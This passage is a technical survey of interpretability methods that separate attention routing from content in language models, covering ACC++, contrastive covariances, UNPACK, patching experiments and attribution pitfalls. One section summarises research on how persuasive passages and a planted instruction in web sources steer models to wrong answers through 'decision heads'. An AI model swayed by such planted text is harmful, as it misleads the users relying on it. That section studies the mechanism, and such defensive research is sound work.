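Sparse autoencoders leave errors and take a lot of training. Attention-causal communication, or ACC, instead looks for directions in the head's own weights. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved it into ACC++. Both versions use the singular value decomposition, the method that gave Gross and colleagues their one-pattern description of a small model's attention:

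s_ij = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

Each k pairs a query direction u_k with a key direction v_k, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. ACC++ also splits x_i into the outputs of earlier components and treats each combination of a component and a direction as a candidate "signal". It ranks the signals by their effect on a chosen attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It does the same for the key side, then repeats the process for the earlier heads it has found.

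The original ACC chose components and directions separately and used a linear substitute for the softmax. ACC++ uses the softmax itself, so it gives no credit to a signal that raises every position's score equally. This change and the more precise signals reduced the average circuit on indirect-object prompts from 7,086 connections to 215 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small.

A smaller circuit is easier to read, but not necessarily right. The drop in attention weight when ACC++'s signals are removed is also weak evidence, because ACC++ stops only when removing them has that effect. Better evidence is that its circuits overlap substantially with those found by patching, and that removing some of the signals often affects the model's answers while barely changing the residual stream. An automated test found that short descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small better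 than chance, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

ACC++ also shows that in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, name mover 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) receives markedly different signals depending on whether the indirect object comes before or after the other name. When it comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. This fits the evidence that the S-inhibition signal is mostly about position.

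In another example, Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An MLP writes a feature that makes a later head attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". But ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write such a feature, so its explanation of attention stops at the MLP's own selection step.

Another approach starts from a feature the researcher has already chosen. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) collect queries with two sets of keys, one that matches the query on that feature and one that doesn't. For each set, they make a table of the average products of query and key entries, then subtract one table from the other. Other features contribute equally to both tables, so they cancel.

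For example, suppose the queries and keys have two independent entries, each 1 or −1, and the feature of interest is the first. The product of the first entries is 1 when the feature matches and −1 when it doesn't, so the difference between the tables is 2 in the cell for the first entries and zero everywhere else. Its singular value decomposition gives the feature's query and key directions, and the number of large singular values gives the feature's dimension.

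In small attention heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the true dimensions when the head had enough room for both features. Otherwise, the head compressed them into shared directions and the method recovered the wrong dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that find an object's box in prompts such as "the jam is in box Z". The objects' order took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping the keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Some of the score remained unexplained, and the method can't find features that researchers haven't chosen to test.

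The last method, UNPACK, returns whole paths through the model. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) start with the score of the predicted word and pass credit backwards. At each attention head, they divide the credit among the positions the head attended to, then among the earlier components that shaped its keys, queries and values. They divide each MLP into memories, as Geva and colleagues do.

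They compared this with versions that pass credit only through the keys. On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, the versions with all three branches ranked the indirect object as the most important word 98–99% of the time, ignoring the marker at the start of the text. The key-only versions did so 38–58% of the time. The method also recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by patching:

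| Connection | Branch | Median rank among earlier heads | Found among the top 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

The ranks are more informative than the last column, since a place in the top 100 is easy to reach in a model with 144 heads. But the ranks depend on looking in the right branch. Chen and colleagues filtered each ranking by the branch already known to matter, and they acknowledge that without such a filter, MLPs and early heads receive a lot of credit simply because many paths pass through them. UNPACK also gives each branch a third of the credit. This split is a convention, like the half rule in relevance propagation, so UNPACK's figures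 can't show how much of an effect came from the routing.

| Method | Explains attention by | Requires | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key attributions | Pairs of features | Trained autoencoders | Changing the features on selected prompts |
| ACC++ | Earlier components writing along particular directions | An attention threshold | Removing signals, and overlap with known circuits |
| Contrastive covariances | A subspace for each chosen feature | Matching and non-matching examples | Artificial data, and swapping coordinates in two language models |
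| UNPACK | Paths labelled by key, query or value branch | One run of the model | Recovering the indirect-object circuit |

ACC++ and UNPACK rely heavily on the same well-studied task, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The contrastive method was tested most directly, on artificial data for which the researchers knew the correct answer, but its success there doesn't guarantee that it finds all the relevant features in a language model.

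Other researchers break up the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the query and key matrices into simpler components and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses this kind of decomposition to connect parts of an S-inhibition head's output to the query components of head 11.10, which attends to names and makes the model less likely to predict them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model to use fewer attention connections, then identifies the query and key features behind those that remain.

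### A routing feature behind persuasion

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the explanation of the routing is unusually short. Models were given multiple-choice questions with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In four models, one or two middle-layer heads accounted for most of the change when the model switched to that answer. These "decision heads" copy the option they attend to.

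The researchers tested whether persuasion works through the routing by restoring parts of a decision head to their state on a neutral version of the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points this raised the probability of the correct answer, on average, for questions where persuasion had succeeded.

| Model | Attention pattern restored | Whole head output restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42 | 47 |
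| Gemma 3 12B | 57 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 4B, head 29 | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen 3 4B, head 31 | 28 | 36 |

Restoring the attention pattern alone achieved 71–89% of the full effect. The rest may not be due to content, because the researchers restored attention only over the list of answers, not the whole prompt. In a second task, the models chose between web sources, one of which contained a planted instruction. There, the effect of restoring the pattern alone was within half a point of the full effect for four of the five heads.

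Sun and colleagues then looked for one query direction u_q and one key direction u_k that reproduce the decision head's scores as closely as possible:

s_ij ≈ (u_q · x_i) (u_qᵀ B u_k) (u_k · x_j)

If we ignore position encoding, the first two factors are the same for every option, and their product is positive. The ranking of the options therefore depends only on u_k · x_j. If the product is 2 and the values of u_k · x_j are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the first option gets about 81% of the attention. If persuasion swaps the first two values, the second option gets that share instead.

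On new prompts, this approximation was good at identifying the position that received the most attention from the head, but less accurate about the rest of the pattern. The position it ranked highest received, on average, at most 0.07 less attention than the true top position, but only 64–83% of its top three positions matched the true top three. Raising the feature on a chosen option made the models select that option more often, while the same change to the value vectors had a negligible effect.

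The routing feature comes from earlier heads that attend to keywords in the persuasive passage. When the researchers changed those heads' outputs but held the decision heads' attention patterns fixed, most of the effect on the answer disappeared. So the earlier heads' content affects the answer mainly by changing where the decision heads attend, as in the indirect-object circuit.

A single dimension may be enough only because the task is narrow. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't accurately reproduce attention patterns on general text with a reasonable number of one-dimensional query-key features. Kamath and colleagues found at least two independent matches behind one step in the prompt "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary". One linked "Mary" to the token after "Mary", and the other linked features for the names of aunts and uncles.

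The answer-selection head that Luger and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the same conclusion. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find relevant content in many settings, including dialogue, using different features in each. Its key weights map features that are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream to similar directions. A decision head could therefore make a simple final comparison even if many different features feed into it.

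### Induction heads with random query and key weights

If a head's routing depends on what earlier layers write, training might be able to change the routing without changing the head's query and key weights. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* In their Frozen-QK models, the query and key weights stay at their random starting values while everything else is trained.

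This differs from frozen routing because the attention patterns still change with the input, even though the weights are fixed. For comparison, the researchers also trained MixiT, a design whose attention patterns are random and identical for every input.

| Model | Repeated induction | Retrieval | Log-perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 |
| Frozen-QK | 96.73% | 97.01% | 3.07 |
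| MixiT | 48.58% | 11.24% | 3.73 |

In the retrieval task, the model receives up to 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one symbol. A Frozen-QK model solved it with an ordinary-looking induction circuit, in which a first-layer head attended to the previous token and a second-layer head attended to the correct answer. MixiT couldn't form such a circuit, so attention patterns that depend on the input seem necessary for this task.

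The K-composition term, t_iᵀ B M₁ t_k, suggests how this is possible. The term depends only on the product B M₁, so the earlier head's M₁ can adapt to a random B. In one dimension, if B is fixed at −0.3, an M₁ of −10 gives the same product as a B of 1 and an M₁ of 3. Training can also change the token vectors and the MLPs. The model can therefore learn where to attend by learning to write information in whatever form the random queries and keys compare.

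This means that a model can learn its routing in weights that the usual split assigns to content. The query and key weights would be the same before and after training, even though the attention patterns had become useful. Ordinary models may not learn this way, since they can adjust both sets of weights. Keeping the query and key weights random also hurts performance. Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive at language modelling, but the difference of 0.29 in the table corresponds to a perplexity about a third higher than the standard model's, and on another collection of web text it was about 12% higher. Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy also fell faster than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew.

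### Whether the halves can be traced apart

For a single head on a single input, these methods largely separate routing from content. The query-key terms explain the score, and the value and output weights explain what the head moved, so a researcher can read the two separately. This is true of the "gleam" example and of the decision heads, whose value and output weights do little more than copy.

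An explanation that spans several layers alternates between routing and content, and it needs both. In Haiku, the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" partly because the "Sally" token carries a feature meaning that it is an aunt's or uncle's name. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the key side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The feature is content that an earlier head moved to "Sally" from the first "Aunt". That head attended to "Aunt" because its query-key terms, which determine routing, match first names with the titles before them.

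The tokens can also hide these steps. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", which would have looked like noise in a plot of the attention pattern. An earlier head had attended to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head tends to link places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

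Some evidence suggests a closer link, in which each unit of attention has its own characteristic combination of routing and content. Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, in which each feature has learned content to move and a learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns to move it with. These features were somewhat easier to interpret than ordinary autoencoder features moved through a single head. In a numerical comparison, features learned without regard to attention did no better in most conditions. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that routing and content are probably coupled, but they describe the results as preliminary, and the methods compared also differ in other ways.

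The same experiments raise a problem for methods that explain one head at a time. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. If attention features are spread across several heads, a complete account of one head's scores may explain only part of why the information moved.

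## Whether changing one half leaves the other alone

A researcher can always overwrite one factor where the two are multiplied, even if training has linked them. Experiments on causal separation therefore mostly test whether the output then changes as the split between routing and content predicts.

### Patching a pattern or a whole output

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested an unusual prediction of the split between routing and content in attention, using looped transformers, which pass each input through the same layers several times. Their small models read a list of links such as A → B, with one outgoing link per node, and predict where a walk ends after a given number of steps. Each link has a known place in the text, so a head that attends to A's link can read B from it.

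The test needs two runs with different lists. In run 1, the walk has reached C and the list contains C → D, so the model answers D. In run 2, the walk has reached A and the list contains A → B, so the model answers B. But run 2's list also contains C → E. Let α₁ and α₂ be a head's attention patterns in the two runs, and V₁ and V₂ its value vectors. The researchers overwrite the head's output in run 2:

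| Patch from run 1 | Head output in run 2 | Link the head reads | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | α₂V₂ | A → B | B |
| Pattern only | α₁V₂ | C → E | E |
| Whole output | α₁V₁ | C → D | D |

Patching only the attention pattern should make the head attend to the same position as in run 1 but read the item at that position in run 2's list. The answer E is good evidence for the split because neither run produces it without the patch.

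Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. They fine-tuned it to read ten sentences like "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and name who has the letter after a given number of transfers. They chose which heads to patch using separate examples, then patched one head in the small models and sixteen in Ouro.

| | Small graph models | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern patch gives E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
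| Output patch gives D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

There are ten possible answers, so these rates are far above chance. The full results for Ouro's 256 pairs of runs also show what happened when the prediction failed:

| Patch | B | D | E | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Whole output | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Value vectors only | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Pattern, but in other heads of the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
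| Pattern from the wrong loop | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

The pattern patch never produced D, so none of its 74 failures came from run 1's answer carrying over. In half of them, the patch didn't change the answer, perhaps because heads outside the chosen sixteen still carried run 2's choice. In the other half, the model gave a fourth answer, which the split doesn't explain. Ordinary mistakes can account for only a few of these, since the unpatched model got 252 of the 256 pairs right.

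The split predicts the result for the value vectors, so the result isn't evidence that content doesn't matter. The two lists share seven of their ten transfers, so run 2's pattern usually retrieves the same name from run 1's value vectors as from run 2's.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a linear layer to adjust the state before one extra loop, so that the same frozen layers advance the walk by one or two steps. Copying the attention patterns from the two-step run into the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying them in the other direction raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

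Ouro solved 251 of 256 eight-step problems with a similar steering layer and none without it. Copying only the steered run's attention patterns in the sixteen heads let it solve 248, while copying only that run's value vectors let it solve none. In the small models, steered patterns alone raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under full steering, so other parts of the state also mattered.

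Three features of these experiments favour the split. The researchers selected the three small models because their intermediate answers sometimes advanced by one step and sometimes by two. For the pattern and output patches in those models, they counted only pairs where both unpatched runs were correct. Finally, following links is a lookup task in which each answer is stored at a definite place. Predictions would be less clear for a head that blends information from many positions.

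### Freezing one branch of a gated MLP

Vicidomini's pairs of true and false sentences allow a similar test for gated MLPs. For each pair, Vicidomini subtracts the false sentence's residual stream from the true sentence's, then takes the direction that best captures these differences across pairs. A sentence's truth score is its position along this direction. The AUC is the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

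Both sentences end in a full stop, and Vicidomini reads the stream at that token. Because the token is the same in both, any difference must come from earlier tokens. Without the full stop, the score would partly reflect which word came last, such as "star" or "planet".

The AUC for reading truth peaks in the middle layers and then usually falls. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, it drops from 0.793 to 0.712 over the three layers after the peak. With the MLPs in those layers switched off, it ends at 0.815, so the MLPs seem to make truth harder to read. This result doesn't show which branch of the MLP is responsible.

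To find out, Vicidomini freezes one branch at a time, only at the final position, by setting it to its average over the two sentences. For one layer, each freeze removes exactly one of the two terms in the symmetric product identity.

Suppose a neuron's gate activation is 3 for the true sentence and 1 for the false one, and its up activation is 2 for the true sentence and 6 for the false one. Both products are 6, so the neuron's output doesn't distinguish the sentences. Freezing the gate at 2 gives outputs of 4 and 12, and freezing the up branch at 4 gives 12 and 4. Freezing one branch can therefore reveal a difference in the other that the frozen branch had been cancelling.

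| Model | AUC without a freeze | Gain from freezing the gate | Gain from freezing the up branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.712 | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.793 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.551 | 0.028 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.740 | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.555 | 0.045 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.765 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.574 | 0.113 | 0.103 |

In six of the seven models, freezing the up branch restored two to eight times as much signal as freezing the gate. The factor of eight is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a gain of 0.008, which is smaller than the sampling error of a single AUC (about 0.022). In TinyLlama, freezing the gate restored slightly more signal, but the difference is also too small to mean much. Comparing the two freezes on the same sentences should reduce the error of the difference, but Vicidomini doesn't estimate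 by how much.

The up branch seems to cause most of the damage in most of these models. However, TinyLlama has the same architecture as the Llama models but different training, so the form of a SwiGLU layer doesn't determine which branch matters more.

The gate figures come from averaging after silu, since averaging before it reversed the sign of the result. To see how the two differ, suppose a neuron's gate input p is 2 for one sentence and −2 for the other:

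| Where the average is taken | Frozen gate activation |
|---|---|
| After silu | (1.76 − 0.24) / 2 = 0.76 |
| Before silu | silu(0) = 0 |

The second version shuts the neuron off completely, so the up branch can't contribute either. An intervention meant to change the routing therefore also removes the content.

The AUC measures what a researcher can read from the stream, which may differ from what the model uses. Vicidomini also finds a new truth direction after each freeze, so a gain doesn't mean the original direction has recovered. When the MLPs of Qwen2.5 1.5B were off, the AUC was 0.815 along the new direction but 0.757 along the original one. All seven models have fewer than 4 billion parameters. The test also has no layer-level counterpart in mixture-of-experts models.

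### Steering, blocking and rewriting experts

In an expert layer, a researcher can change which experts run or what a particular expert writes. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did both in small language models with 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert reads one number from the stream, applies silu and writes a multiple of a fixed output vector.

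The router turns each token's vector into a position in a 64-dimensional space, where every expert has a centre. It picks the experts whose centres have the highest cosine similarity to the token's position. To steer the routing, Ternovtsii and Bilak add a multiple λ of the target expert's centre to the token's position and rescale the result to length 1:

steered position = normalise(position + λ · centre)

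With λ = 1, steering a position of (1, 0) towards a target expert centred at (0, 1) moves it to about (0.71, 0.71). Its similarity to the target rises from 0 to 0.71, but its similarity to an expert centred at (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.71. The intervention therefore also changes the scores of experts that the researcher didn't choose.

Steering towards an expert associated with time raised the total probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. Across 44 prompts, some unrelated to time, the probability rose for 98% of prompts and the median increase was 321%. For place words, the median increase was 56% across 39 prompts.

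Preventing an expert from running tests whether the model needs it. Blocking one time-related expert reduced the probability of time words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking a place-related expert reduced the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because a layer runs only a few of its 1,024 experts for each token, so a random one would rarely have been running. This probably also explains why blocking experts for cardinal numbers and discourse words had almost no effect. A fairer control would block another expert that had been running.

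The clearest test of an expert's content is to replace its output vector and leave the router alone. In that layer, the router still selects the expert as before, and only the expert's output changes. Doing this to a place-related expert reduced the probability of place words by 45.8%, with no change on control prompts. Blocking an expert instead lets another take its place and changes the weights of the others, so it changes the routing as well as removing the expert's content.

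Changing the routing to one expert while leaving the others alone is harder. The researchers steered towards two experts at once, first in the same layer and then in different layers:

| Experts | Increase when steered alone | Increase when steered together |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place, same layer | 567% and 44% | 41% and 35% |
| Time and cardinal numbers, different layers | 567% and 19% | 513% and 18% |

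The two additions interfere when made in the same layer because both move the same routing position. Ordinary linear routers partly avoid this because a researcher can raise one expert's score directly. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that doing so also steers the output, with a 293% increase for place words. The added expert still displaces another or takes some of its weight.

The models have only 76 to 84 million parameters, and the labels fit a minority of experts. The researchers inspected the experts and judged about 15% to have one clear meaning and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. The results are evidence that some experts with simple content can be causally controlled. But experts in large models are full MLPs, and replacing one output vector would change only a small part of an expert's output.

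### Gradients that miss routing effects

Patching every component of a large model takes too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, examined this method, called attribution patching. It multiplies the change that a patch would make to an activation by the gradient of the output measure:

estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation) · gradient

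Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. But the estimates can miss the effects of queries and keys when the softmax is saturated, with nearly all the attention on one position.

Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first one's score is higher by 6, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch to its key lowers its score by 8, which reduces its weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. Before the patch, the gradient of the weight with respect to the score is only about 0.0025, so a researcher using it would estimate a drop of 0.02, underestimating the change in routing by a factor of more than 40.

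The fix is to recompute the softmax with the patched query or key, then use the gradient only to estimate how the new attention weights affect the output. In the example, this gives the correct drop of 0.88 before any approximation. In a test on attention components in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the fix accounted for most of the improvement.

Kramár and colleagues also found that opposite effects can nearly cancel, which makes the total easy to underestimate. A component might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1. They address this by repeating the estimate, each time removing the gradient through a different later layer.

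Saturation also occurs outside attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example where removing a feature changes the output by 0.993 but the gradient at the starting point is 0.034. Integrated Gradients corrects this by using gradients along the whole path between the two inputs.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identify a problem that even exact patching can miss, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their value vectors are the single numbers 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. Removing the first position's score moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third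 position, and the output falls to 0.

The gradient with respect to one score shows the same cancellation, because it depends on how much that position's content differs from the head's current output. In the example, the gradient is zero for the first two positions because their content equals the output, and zero for the third because it has no weight. A researcher who tested one score at a time would conclude that the routing didn't matter, although it determines whether the output is 1 or 0. Edin and colleagues found cases of self-repair in every input they checked.

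Their correction flattens the softmax during the backward pass by dividing the scores by 2. With scores of 6, 6 and 0 in the same example, the gradient for the first score rises from about 0.0006 to 0.006. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) lists this correction together with the half rule for products. The flattened gradient only approximates the effect of changing several scores together, and it assumes that a patch would affect all of them. That assumption holds if a component shapes the attention to both positions, but not if it affects only the first.

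Edin and colleagues combined the softmax correction with two others, one that freezes normalisation and one that halves the gradients of products. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the combination scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task. The softmax correction may explain only a small part of this improvement. In a related test on word importance in Gemma 2 2B, the full method scored 0.59 on one set of questions (higher is better). Its score fell to 0.53 without the softmax correction, 0.37 without frozen normalisation and 0.09 without halved gradients.

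### Visible weights without a measurable effect

A large routing weight doesn't guarantee a large causal effect. Javadov (2026) tested this in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model with block attention residuals. Instead of adding every layer's output to the stream, this design uses a softmax to mix information from earlier depths before each attention or MLP layer. The model computes the mixture weights as part of its normal operation, so researchers can read them directly.

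Javadov grouped the sources into the token's original vector, the current block of layers, the most recently completed block, and older blocks. To test a group, he removed it and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, removing the last source leaves 0.67 and 0.33. The task was to recall which value went with a name in a short list. The effects below are reductions in the log-probability of the correct answer.

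| Source | Weight before attention | Effect | Weight before MLP | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vector | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Most recently completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

Before the MLPs, the original token vector had less than half the current block's weight but five times its effect. The most recently completed block received nearly a tenth of the weight but had no detectable effect. Averages over layers also hide where a source matters, since almost all of the original token vector's effect came from MLPs in the first third of the model.

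A comparison model shows that routing weights can even be independent of the text. Javadov loaded an ordinary Qwen3 model into the same software, which gave it fixed mixing weights. With S sources available, the current block's weight was

e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

This weight is 0.95 for two sources and 0.74 for eight, regardless of the input. Removing any group except the current block changed the log-probability by at most 0.02. A plot of these weights would show only the software's formula, although it would look like a routing pattern.

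The lack of an effect in the trained model doesn't prove that the most recently completed block carries no useful information. Other sources might supply the same information when that block is missing, as the second position does in the self-repair example. Javadov also tested only one trained model, which chose the correct answer from four options 54% of the time. The experiment is still a good reason to test a routing weight before interpreting its size.

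### What a valid test needs

A test of one factor should use matched inputs. An attention pattern is a list of weights for numbered positions, so copying it between unaligned texts can point the head at the wrong words. The walk experiments avoid this by keeping corresponding names at the same positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, also use mirrored pairs, where each input is the source of the patch once and the target once. Testing both directions matters because opening a gate may have a different effect from closing it.

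Researchers also need to state exactly where they intervene. "We froze the gate" could mean freezing the input to silu or its output, and the two gave opposite results in Vicidomini's experiment. In attention, replacing the scores before the softmax lets the weights adjust, but replacing the weights directly does not. In mixture-of-experts layers, changing a score may change which experts run, while changing a weight after selection affects only the experts already chosen.

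The interventions on the two factors should be symmetric and cover the same positions and layers. Replacing each branch with its average over the same pair is a fairer comparison than setting the gate to zero and the up branch to its average. A third run that patches both factors together gives a joint effect to compare with the separate ones.

That reference is especially important when researchers use training to choose what to patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state changes the output by 2, one part might contribute 6 and the rest −4. Training that rewards a large effect will tend to select the first part, even though the whole state's effect is only 2. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, one learned direction in the final state changed the output three times as much as copying the entire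 state. Changing the training objective to match the whole-state effect removed most of these excesses.

Later layers should be left free to change, because a patch may alter what they attend to. A second run with later attention patterns frozen can then measure how much of the effect depends on those changes. If a patch changes the output by 5 when later layers are free and by 2 when their attention patterns are frozen, 3 of the 5 depends on later changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this comparison and find that learned patches inside the network have a larger effect than patching the whole state, mostly through attention. Researchers need both runs because the frozen run leaves out this part of the effect, and the free run alone can make content that later heads moved from elsewhere appear to come from the patched component.
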